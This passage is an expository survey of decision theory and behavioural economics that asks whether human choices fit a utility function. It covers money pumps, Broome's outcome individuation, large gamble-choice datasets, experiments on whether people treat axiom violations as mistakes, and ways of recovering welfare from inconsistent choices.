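We could also test this claim. Suppose the money will go to a charity and the person choosing will never learn how much it received. They can't be disappointed, so anyone who made the two choices only to avoid disappointment should stop making them. If people still made them, a defender could say that they felt guilty about gambling with a charity's money. That might be true, but a defender who adds a new feeling after every failed prediction moves closer to the trivial function again.

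Measuring d is difficult too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method won't work, because we can't offer someone a coin toss between $5 million and "nothing after turning down a sure million" unless they have turned down a sure million. We would have to estimate d from the choices it was supposed to explain, or from other evidence, such as how people say they feel.

### Which differences should count?

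In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's example is Maurice, who has three ways to spend a holiday. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after refusing Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing the mountains. Under Broome's rule, the two are different if and only if it is reasonable for Maurice to mind being a coward in this way.

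The rule gives sensible results in many of the experiments. Good manners can be a reason to treat the last apple as a different outcome, but it is hard to see how the colour of an account or a request for a price could be one. So we can use the rule to explain the polite guest's choice without excusing every preference reversal.

The main objection to Broome's rule is that it brings value judgments into a theory many people hoped would be purely formal. Economists and decision theorists often say that rationality requires only that people's preferences be consistent, whatever those preferences are. Under Broome's rule, we can't check whether Maurice's preferences are consistent until we decide whether he is right to care about cowardice. Broome accepts this. He thinks a consistency requirement rules nothing out unless there are some limits on which preferences are reasonable, because anyone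 can escape it by dividing outcomes more finely.

We could instead let the person decide which differences matter. The philosopher James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we ask people whether they had the finer distinction in mind. If Maurice was thinking about cowardice, his preferences are coherent, whatever we think of his reasons. Asking them respects people's values, but it relies on honest and accurate answers, and people can invent a reason after choosing.

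Commenters on a forum post called *Against utility functions* discussed a harder case, a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. He might enjoy the variety, just as people alternate between sleeping and waking without contradicting themselves, or he might regret every change. One commenter thought talking to him would show which was true, since he could comfortably say he liked switching if he did, but would become defensive if he didn't. The same commenter suggested that he might want both intimacy and freedom all along but notice only the one he lacks, in which case his values could be stable even though his choices keep changing.

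Which differences between options should count depends on the claim we are testing. To test whether a person's considered values fit one utility function, we should count the differences they would endorse as reasons, and Broome would add that the reasons must be good ones. If we only want to describe behaviour, any difference can count, even the colour of an account, as long as we choose the description before we see the choices and keep it for new ones. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation passes that test because it still rules out some rankings of menus.

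### Stable tastes behind changing behaviour

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for treating preferences as complicated but stable. They proposed that economists assume tastes don't change capriciously or differ much between people. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices, income or something else that affects what people can get, rather than a change in tastes.

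To make this work, Stigler and Becker distinguished the goods people buy from the things they ultimately want, which people produce using goods, time and skill. In one of their examples, someone who listens to a lot of music learns to appreciate it, and so gets more enjoyment from each later hour of listening.

Suppose an evening at the cinema always gives a person 5 units of enjoyment. Their first evening at the opera gives them 2 units, and each later one gives half a unit more than the last. If they consider only the coming evening, they pick the cinema. But if a friend takes them to the opera eight times, the next visit will give them 6 units, and they will start choosing the opera. Their ranking of the two has reversed, though they have wanted as much enjoyment as possible all along. A person who looked further ahead might go to the opera from the start, because later visits would be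 more enjoyable than the cinema.

Unlike the trivial function, this theory makes predictions that could turn out to be false. It implies that a taste for opera should follow exposure to it, and that people should think about the future when they take up a habit. Becker and Kevin Murphy extended it to addiction in 1988, and their model predicts that smokers will cut back when they learn that cigarette prices will rise. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that American smokers smoked less after a state passed a tax increase but before it took effect. But they also showed that smokers with present bias would do the same, so the finding shows that smokers look ahead, but not that they have one stable ranking over time.

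Nobody can directly observe a person's skill at appreciating music, which is a weakness of Stigler and Becker's approach. An economist who can assume any level of skill at any time can explain any change in behaviour, just as one who can assume a change of taste can. The theory can be tested only if something measurable, such as the number of concerts the person has attended, determines the skill.

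Economists have defended unselfish behaviour along similar lines, by adding other people's outcomes to the utility function. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple function for people who dislike inequality. If a person receives x and somebody else receives y, the person's utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much they mind having less than the other person, and β how much they mind having more. The function explains why people often reject low offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose a player with an α of 0.5 is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so they reject the offer and get 0. If they are offered $3, accepting has a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so they take the money. A player who turns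 down money can therefore still be maximising a utility function, as long as the function also takes into account what the other player gets.

But the function gives a division the same value however it came about. In 2003, Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people do too. They kept the proposal the same, with 8 points for the first player and 2 for the second, and changed what else the first player could have proposed.

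| What the first player could have proposed instead | Share who rejected $2 |
|---|---|
| $5 each | 44 percent |
| Keeping $2 and giving $8 | 27 percent |
| Nothing else | 18 percent |
| Keeping all $10 | 9 percent |

People seem to care how fairly the other player treated them as well as how much each player gets, so the description of an outcome has to include what the first player turned down. This makes the list of outcomes longer, but Broome's rule justifies the addition because most people think it reasonable to resent a deliberate slight. The addition also yields new predictions. For example, people should mind an unequal division less if a computer chose it at random.

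### Complex values may still be incoherent

Readers can easily confuse this defence with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, made since the late 2000s, that human values are complex. Yudkowsky argues that no short rule captures everything people care about, and that leaving out even one thing can be disastrous. For instance, under a rule that included pleasure but not boredom, the best possible future might be the same pleasant moment repeated for ever.

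Even if this is right, it doesn't show that human values are coherent. Someone with circular preferences over three pizzas has no utility function, though the preferences are simple. Someone who scores every possible life on a thousand features, with fixed weights, does have one. A person could also care about a thousand features and weigh them differently from day to day. Whether a utility function exists depends on how the features combine, and even a long list of features doesn't show that.

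### Testing the defence on thousands of gambles

If people have complicated but stable utility functions, a flexible enough function fitted to some of their choices should predict others. Most experiments are too small to test this, because a flexible function can fit a few dozen choices by accident. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, therefore collected choices between 9,831 different pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many pairs as in the largest earlier dataset.

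They then trained neural networks, which can learn almost any function from examples, to predict how often people would choose each gamble. They restricted some networks to follow a particular theory. The network for expected utility could learn any utility function for money, but had to weight the utilities by their probabilities and add them up. The network for prospect theory could also learn to distort the probabilities. The least restricted network took both gambles as input together and could combine the information in any way.

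| Model | Share of problems in which it picked the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with the best-fitting utility function | 81.4 percent |
| Prospect theory with the best-fitting functions | 82.3 percent |
| A mixture of theories that depends on both gambles | 84.2 percent |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8 percent |

In 1,000 new problems, a fixed utility function for money would predict the more popular gamble about 814 times, and the unrestricted network would do so about 848 times. The older theory predicts well, but it makes systematic mistakes that a better model can avoid.

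The most direct test of the defence used another network, which could give each gamble any value as long as that value didn't depend on the other gamble. That is an ordinal utility function over gambles with no limit on its complexity. It improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. But letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative produced the largest improvement, so a function that gives each gamble the same value in every comparison couldn't fully describe people's choices, however complicated it was.

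The mixture of theories gives some idea of what was missing. It switches between two utility functions, only one of which gives losses extra weight, and between two ways of treating probabilities, one of which exaggerates small ones. Which functions it uses depends mostly on features of both gambles' payoffs, such as the highest and lowest payoffs and how widely they vary. It also handles problems separately when one gamble is better in every respect. This fairly simple model achieved about four fifths of the unrestricted network's gain in accuracy over expected utility.

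These results are about groups, though. According to *choices13k*, the online record of the data, each participant answered a given problem five times, and the researchers averaged the answers over participants. A group can behave as if a gamble's value depended on the alternative even if every member has a fixed ranking, just as the adviser's majority choices were circular although each day's ranking was transitive. Peterson and colleagues also adapted the mixture model to individual participants, and it still predicted their choices better than prospect theory did. Its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory, so the predictions were typically off by about 24 and 25 percentage points, respectively. Averaging therefore doesn't fully explain the model's advantage, but the advantage is small for individuals.

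Better predictions from a context-dependent model also don't prove that anyone's preferences are circular. Some pairs of gambles may be harder to compare, so people make more mistakes on them. An unrestricted network can learn where those mistakes occur, while a network that values each gamble separately can't. Still, the experiment is evidence against the view that people's choices follow a single fixed function that psychologists haven't thought of yet.

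Someone defending utility functions could add the rejected gamble to the description of the outcome, as Falk and colleagues' results require for unfair offers. People might regret a loss more if the other gamble was safe. But Peterson and colleagues found that existing theories in which context affects a gamble's value predicted choices no better than prospect theory. The defender would need a new explanation that also predicts new choices.

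Newer datasets cover other kinds of decision. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games and found that a neural network predicted them better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. This is weaker evidence about utility functions, because a player's choice also depends on what they expect the other player to do. A study abstract included in NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions* reports that such models can capture behaviour across a wide range of domains. Accurate prediction shows that human behaviour has patterns, but the patterns needn't come from a ranking of outcomes.

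### Usefulness instead of possibility

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), Kaj Sotala argued that we should ask which model of a person's preferences is most useful and least likely to mislead us, and not spend much time on whether a utility function could describe them. He accepted that an "insanely complex" utility function might, but said that infinitely many other kinds of model might too. He thought utility functions suit an artificial agent that we want to be predictable, but that people aren't like that.

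Sotala took part of his case from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who had listed three things that utility theories don't explain: why an outcome has the utility it does, why utilities change over time, and how people deliberate, including why they hesitate and why their choice can depend on how long they think. Sotala preferred decision field theory because it is meant to explain deliberation, though he noted that the 1993 version also kept payoffs fixed over time.

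One commenter replied that a model is useful only if it predicts better than the alternatives, and that microeconomics predicts behaviour quite well with a very simple model of rational choice. For example, economists expect people to buy less of something when its price rises, and shortages when a government holds rents or fuel prices below the market level. The commenter said that decision field theory had been tried only in artificial laboratory tasks. Sotala conceded that treating people as if they had utility functions can be useful, provided we remember that this is a simplification for certain situations.

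Peterson and colleagues' results partly support the commenter. When they trained their networks on only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, simpler theories devised by researchers tended to predict better than the networks. A utility function for money also came fairly close to the best available accuracy. Anyone with little data, or with many decisions to predict at once, may do well to start with a simple function.

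But successful predictions about prices are weaker evidence for utility functions than they seem. In 1962 Becker showed that demand would usually fall as prices rose even if people chose at random. Suppose each shopper has $10 and splits it at random between apples and other goods. When apples cost $1, a shopper can buy anything from 0 to 10 apples and buys 5 on average. When apples cost $2, the most they can buy is 5, and the average falls to 2.5. The higher price reduces demand because it limits what people can afford, and no shopper needs a utility function. To find evidence of one, we have to look at tests that random shoppers would fail, such as the Dutch budget experiment.

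## Are incoherent preferences a mistake, and do people want to correct them?

Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory, but when he first saw Allais's gambles, he made choices that violated it. After thinking it over, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people respond like Savage, their considered values might fit a utility function even though their initial choices don't. Philosophers have argued that everyone ought to respond this way, and economists have recently tested whether people do.

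### Paying to end up where you started

The best-known argument for coherent preferences is the money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to Donald Davidson and his co-authors, who published it in 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a version in which a dean can offer a job candidate three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
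| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the preferred contract has a better title and pays only a little less. But they prefer C to A, because C pays a lot more. They start with A. The dean charges them $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. They now have A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

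The money pump index measured what a trader could have earned from a shopper's actual purchases. Gustafsson's argument is about what could happen, and it relies on these assumptions:

- Someone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a small amount to swap.
- The person's preferences stay the same throughout the trades.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
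- A choice should depend only on the options still available, not on those you turned down earlier.
- If preferences would make someone act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.

Because of the last assumption, it doesn't matter that deans rarely behave like this. Gustafsson isn't claiming that circular preferences cost people money in practice.

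### Foresight and firm plans

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid the simple money pump by looking ahead. If they ever hold B, they will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave them with A after paying $60 in total. They would rather stop at C, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A.

Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. The candidate holds A, and the dean announces three offers in advance. He will make each one only if the candidate has refused the one before:

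1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The candidate would accept the third offer because they prefer C to A, so refusing the second would leave them with C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer and get B. Refusing the first would therefore leave them with B, and they prefer A to B even with $20 less, so they accept the first. Because they think ahead, they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing all three offers.

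Rabinowicz's earlier *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works on people who look ahead, but only if the trader persists with offers. It also assumes that people would trust themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that a pump doesn't need this assumption if the choice that foresight recommends always ends the series, as it does with the three offers above.

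The candidate could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. This works, but at the last step they must turn down C even though they prefer it to A. Gustafsson replies that only the remaining options should guide a choice, and that an option you turned down earlier is a sunk cost. Many people would disagree, since they keep promises and follow personal rules when they would rather not, and don't think this makes them irrational. But the plan is an odd defense of circular preferences, because it works only if the candidate acts against one of them.

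A similar pump works against people who violate independence. In the common ratio problem, many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Suppose such a person holds the 20 percent chance as a two-stage gamble, with a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage and then an 80 percent chance of 4,000. A trader asks for a small fee to go away. If the person refuses and reaches the second stage, the trader will offer to swap the 80 percent chance for a sure 3,000.

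The person knows they would accept that offer. If they don't pay the fee, their gamble therefore becomes a 25 percent chance of 3,000, which they like less, so they pay. They could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing both the fee and the offer.

This money pump works only on people who still prefer the 20 percent chance once they see the two stages, and most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants didn't. Those who wanted the 3,000 would welcome the trader's second offer and have no reason to pay him to leave.

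### Exploiting someone who can't decide

Someone with gaps in their ranking is harder to exploit. The person who can't rank a career in music against a career in law, even if the law firm offers an extra $500 a year, might still lose money through trades. If they have the law job with the extra $500 and a trader offers them music instead, they might accept, since they don't prefer law. If the trader then offers the law job without the extra $500, they might accept that too, and they would have given up $500 a year for nothing. But they had no particular reason to accept either trade. If they stop after the first, they have a career in music, which they don't think is worse than the job they gave up.

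Gustafsson therefore designed a pump in which caution makes the person pay. They again hold the better law job, and the trader will make four offers, each only if they refused the last:

1. Pay $10 and keep the law job.
2. Pay $20 and keep the law job.
3. Swap it for the career in music.
4. Swap it for a slightly worse career in music.

They have no preference about the fourth offer, so they might accept it. Refusing the third therefore risks the worse career in music and can't lead to anything they prefer to the better one, so a cautious person would accept the third. The second offer then becomes a choice between paying $20 and having the career in music, which they can't rank, so they might pay. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $20 fee and can't lead to anything they prefer to paying $10, so they pay $10 to keep a job they already had.

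Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the claim that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes end up worse off than they needed to be. He was responding to writers who use this claim to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. He argues that people with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down.

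In the version with two trades, someone who gave up the better law job for music would refuse the worse law job and keep music. In the version with four offers, someone who refuses to pay $10 won't later pay $20, and someone who turns down the career in music won't later accept a worse one. They can safely refuse the first offer because they will end up with either the job they started with or the better career in music.

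Thornley's rule makes a choice depend on what the person turned down earlier, which Gustafsson's assumptions forbid. But in these examples the rule only settles choices between options the person can't rank, so it never makes them take one they like less. The candidate with circular preferences could follow the rule too, but after refusing B they would have to refuse C at the last step and keep A, even though they prefer C to A. The case against circular preferences is therefore stronger than the case against gaps.

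Someone who follows Thornley's rule avoids losses, but their ranking of careers remains incomplete. They still have no utility function over careers, because whether they take the worse law job depends on whether they have turned down the better one.

Gustafsson also answers the worry that completeness demands too much of a limited mind. For him, having a preference means being disposed to rank two options in a certain way if you compare them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. This is a fair answer, but a calculator gives the same sum however we enter the numbers. In the experiments on choosing and pricing, people's rankings changed depending on whether they were asked to choose between the options or price them.

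These arguments are all about how people ought to choose, so they don't show that people already have a utility function. People can fail to choose that way, just as they can make mistakes in arithmetic. The arguments also don't show which preferences to change. The job candidate can break the cycle by reversing any one of three preferences, leaving the ranking A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. A different utility function represents each ranking, and the threat of losing $60 is no reason to choose one over another.

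### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard their own violations as errors. They count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after understanding the rule and what it implies for their choices. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered transitivity, independence and four other rules:

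- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A from A and B.
- Dominance: if one gamble is at least as likely as another to pay more than any given amount, you choose it.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both of them doesn't change your choice.
- Consistency: you make the same choice whenever you face the same two gambles.

The researchers illustrated each rule with coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. Participants decided whether to let the rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves. For example, suppose someone accepted transitivity and then chose gamble A over B and B over C. If that rule was selected for payment, they would automatically get A instead of choosing between A and C.

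People might accept a rule to save effort, or because they think the researchers approve of it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each rule with an opposite rule as a control. Under the control for transitivity, for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers C to A. Participants accepted the real rules about 85 percent of the time and the controls about 10 percent of the time.

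Participants then chose between gambles that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

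| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other change. When people's choices conflicted with a control axiom, they changed their choices only 20 percent of the time and dropped the rule 35 percent of the time, so they didn't just defer to any rule they had accepted. They may have left so many conflicts alone because they were tired or confused, or because they thought that a good rule can have exceptions.

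Support for independence was weaker in an online follow-up with 500 people. Seventy-five percent accepted independence and 25 percent accepted its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite, so these revisions are poor evidence that people agreed with independence in particular.

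The follow-up also tested reflective thinking with puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores changed their choices 36 percent of the time and dropped the rule 17 percent of the time. People with above-average scores changed their choices 27 percent of the time and dropped the rule 30 percent of the time. If careful thought led people to accept independence, we would expect the higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the rule less often than the lower scorers.

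### The 2026 replication

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. It compared how often people changed their choices to fit each rule with how often they changed them to fit its control, without giving extra weight to people with many violations. The difference was statistically significant only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The other rules may still appeal to people. For consistency, for example, there was very little to compare because only 5 percent of participants had accepted the control.

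Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment with 451 people, which tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The original result held up but was much weaker. On average, people changed their choices to correct 21 percent of their violations of the rule and 7 percent of their violations of its control axiom, compared with 71 and 17 percent in the original laboratory data. The new participants may have understood the task less well, since 51 percent of them accepted the control axiom. But even for the rule with the best support, people in the online experiment left their choices unchanged in most cases where they had violated it.

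Bayle and colleagues suggest two explanations for the results on independence. People may understand the rule and reject it, or they may find mixtures of gambles too complicated to recognise a violation. Older evidence supports the first explanation. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against independence, and few changed their choices. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse have since found the same in larger studies with real payments.

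Other evidence suggests that people's acceptance of independence depends on how gambles are presented. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people about investing for retirement, describing the same risks in different ways, sometimes in stages. When people saw that their answers conflicted, they tended to revise them in line with independence. This fits the result that most people took the 3,000 once they saw the common ratio problem in stages. People may accept independence when they can see what two gambles share, but reject it or fail to notice it when they see only the overall odds.

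### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the rules look too attractive. A sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one, and coloured circles give nobody a reason to break it. They therefore left out the control axioms and chose gambles that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly", such as these two:

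| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 percent chance of €30, but Gamble 1 offers a 42 percent chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38 percent, so the dominance rule favours Gamble 1. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose Gamble 1 gets nothing and knows Gamble 2 would have paid €30. A person who particularly dislikes such regret might choose Gamble 2 on purpose.

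The main experiment tested whether 237 people in Bonn followed the rules of dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. At the end, participants reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changed their choices to fit it. They called it intentional if the person ended up not endorsing the rule and still broke it.

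The participants had four rules each, which gave 948 cases. The person never broke the rule in 59 percent of cases, and their behaviour was hard to interpret in 16 percent. In the remaining quarter, nearly 70 percent of the violations were intentional.

| Rule | Intentional share, all participants | Intentional share, only those who endorsed the rule at first |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
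| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Herweg and colleagues reached such a different conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck partly because they included people who had rejected a rule from the start and then broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at revisions only by people who had accepted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues also left out those who had rejected it, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule (right-hand column).

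Across the four rules, their figures imply that mistakes then rise from about 30 to 59 percent of the clear cases. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data on the same rules, when people either changed their choices or dropped the rule, they changed their choices about 76 percent of the time. So the choice of whom to include seems to explain more than half of the gap between 30 and 76 percent.

The way the gambles appeared on the screen doesn't seem to explain the rest of the difference. Another 112 people saw the Bonn gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's simpler format. Nobody violated dominance, which was now easy to spot, but 71 to 87 percent of the clear violations of the other three rules were still intentional. The remaining difference could come from the gambles themselves, the missing control axioms or the chance to review several choices at once. Herweg and colleagues changed all three together,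 so their experiment can't separate their effects.

Both ways of counting are open to objection. Leaving out people who reject a rule makes the rule look more popular than it is. But the Bonn experiment counted people as intentional violators if they didn't endorse a rule, broke it and then changed nothing. It counted people as having made a mistake only if they corrected their choices. About 70 percent of the intentional violations came from people who hadn't endorsed the rule at the start. Some of them may have considered and rejected it, but others may have been tired, or may have liked the rule but wanted to choose for themselves. The figure of nearly 70 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many violations people would defend after careful thought.

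### Does reflection lead to one ranking?

Whether people want to correct incoherent preferences depends on which condition they violate. They seem most willing to do so when an irrelevant alternative has changed their choice, though the largest test found that they usually didn't. The evidence on transitivity is mixed. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people with circular choices usually corrected them and rarely dropped the rule, but there were only 41 such conflicts. In an experiment in Bonn, people who had endorsed transitivity and then broken it were almost as likely to abandon it as to correct their choices. Independence has the weakest support, except perhaps when people see a gamble in stages.

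None of these experiments tested completeness, because participants had to choose one gamble or the other. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, as in Raz's example, could follow all the tested rules in the laboratory and still have no ranking of the two careers after years of thought.

Even people who want to be consistent may not be moving towards a ranking they already had. A participant whose three preferences form a cycle can satisfy transitivity by reversing any one of them. To test whether reflection uncovers a particular ranking, researchers would need to show people the same conflict again, in a different order or wording, and see whether they resolve it the same way. Nielsen and Rehbeck had people resolve each conflict separately and only once, so we can't tell from their data whether a second attempt would have produced the same ranking.

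## Can a person's values be recovered from inconsistent choices?

People often leave conflicts between their choices unresolved, but someone else may still need to know what they value. A doctor may have to pick a treatment for an unconscious patient, and an economist may have to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrated the problem with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Suppose one diner takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed first, but never takes jelly when either is available, even if the jelly is at the front. The manager wants to give the diner what they prefer, but has to put something at the front.

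### Counting only choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose following a person's choices where they agree and accepting that there is no answer where they conflict. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that can influence a choice but that an adviser should ignore, such as the order of the desserts. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The diner never takes jelly when cake or fruit is available, so both rank above jelly. Neither cake nor fruit ranks above the other, because the diner sometimes takes each when the other is available.

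This ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't be circular. Suppose cake ranked above fruit, fruit above jelly and jelly above cake. If the cafeteria offered all three, the diner could never take any of them, because each would rank below another. But the diner does take one, so the circle is impossible. The proof depends on what people choose from larger sets as well as from pairs. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in pairs, but takes A when all three are available, A still ranks above B and B above C. A and C are not ranked against each other, because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

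Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs of options must sometimes overrule the person's own choices. For example, ranking cake above fruit implies that the diner chose wrongly on the days they took fruit.

The more strongly ancillary conditions affect people's choices, the fewer options the method can rank. Take the student who would pay $50 for a keyboard after seeing one arbitrary number and $20 after seeing another. The method ranks the keyboard above any sum below $20 and below any sum above $50, but can't rank it against the sums in between. If the two prices were $34 and $36, an ordinary utility function would be a good approximation. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if we counted every conceivable choice situation, conflicts could be so common that choices would be almost useless as a guide.

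They suggest narrowing the gaps by leaving out choices that people made without properly taking in the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. We wouldn't infer that they wanted to be hit by a car. If the diner took cake only because it hid the fruit, we could likewise ignore that choice and conclude that they prefer fruit. But if they saw both desserts every time, we have no such reason to ignore either choice.

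We could also go by what the diner chooses most often, but Bernheim and Rangel caution that there are many ways to count situations, and that people may choose best in a rare one. If the cafeteria puts cake first four days a week, the diner will mostly eat cake because of how the cafeteria arranges its food.

So even a method that defers to people's choices requires a judgment about which conditions are irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if somebody else chose for the person. A red car is still red when a friend picks it, so colour can be part of the outcome. But if a friend chooses the cake and brings it to the diner, the order in which the diner would have seen the desserts no longer applies, so that order can be treated as irrelevant.

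### Correcting mistakes

Many behavioural economists want a fuller ranking, so they treat some of the conflicting choices as mistakes. Sunstein and Thaler, for example, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this approach preference purification, and they criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

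Correcting mistakes is fairly uncontroversial when we know what somebody is trying to do. For example, customers often fail to find the cheapest deal for identical electricity, and we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. It is harder to correct the students in a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Those who had received a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to give it up, while those who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

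Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a formula for correcting inconsistent choices in 2001. In their example, a doctor has inconsistent answers that a patient, now unconscious, gave earlier to questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes the distorted probability weights and the extra weight on losses, which leaves an expected utility function.

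In the common ratio problem, prospect theory gives the sure 3,000 a value of 1,148 and the 80 percent chance of 4,000 a value of only 898, because it weights that chance at 0.61. Replacing this weight with the stated probability of 0.8 raises the gamble's value to 1,182, so the "corrected" person takes it. The correction therefore reverses the choice that most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants made.

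Infante and colleagues ask what mistake such a person made. The experimenter told the person the probability, and they would presumably repeat it correctly if asked. They behaved *as if* maximising expected utility with false beliefs about the odds, but nobody has shown that they were trying to maximise it.

More generally, Infante and colleagues argue that purification presupposes a rational agent inside the person, with complete and consistent preferences that faulty psychology prevents it from acting on. They imagine a SuperReasoner with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the willpower of Gandhi, but the same feelings as the diner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and SuperReasoner feels drawn to whatever is at the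 front, it can take that item without making an error in reasoning. In that case, removing every limitation on the diner's thinking would leave their choices as inconsistent as before.

If a rational person must form a preference anyway, SuperReasoner could pick one arbitrarily, but there is no reason to think the diner already had that preference.

Defenders of purification can reply that they don't need an inner agent. If somebody worries about their health, knows that cake is bad for it and regrets eating it every time, we have evidence that they would choose fruit if they were consistent. This is a good reply, but it relies on facts other than the diner's choices. Without those facts, always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are equally consistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden later acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach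 they had criticised.

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of the same formulas, which they call regularisation. An economist studying unemployment may have to give each job seeker one home address, although some people have two homes and others have none. The address makes the model work, but the economist doesn't claim it is the person's real home. A doctor could likewise use a consistent version of a patient's preferences to reach a decision, without claiming that the patient held those preferences all along.

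### Finding the closest utility function

Another way to handle inconsistent choices is to find the utility function that fits them best. Researchers who train AI systems often do this with a model of random choice called "noisy rationality". In the usual version, the probability of choosing option x is proportional to exp(β·u(x)), where u(x) is the utility of x and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

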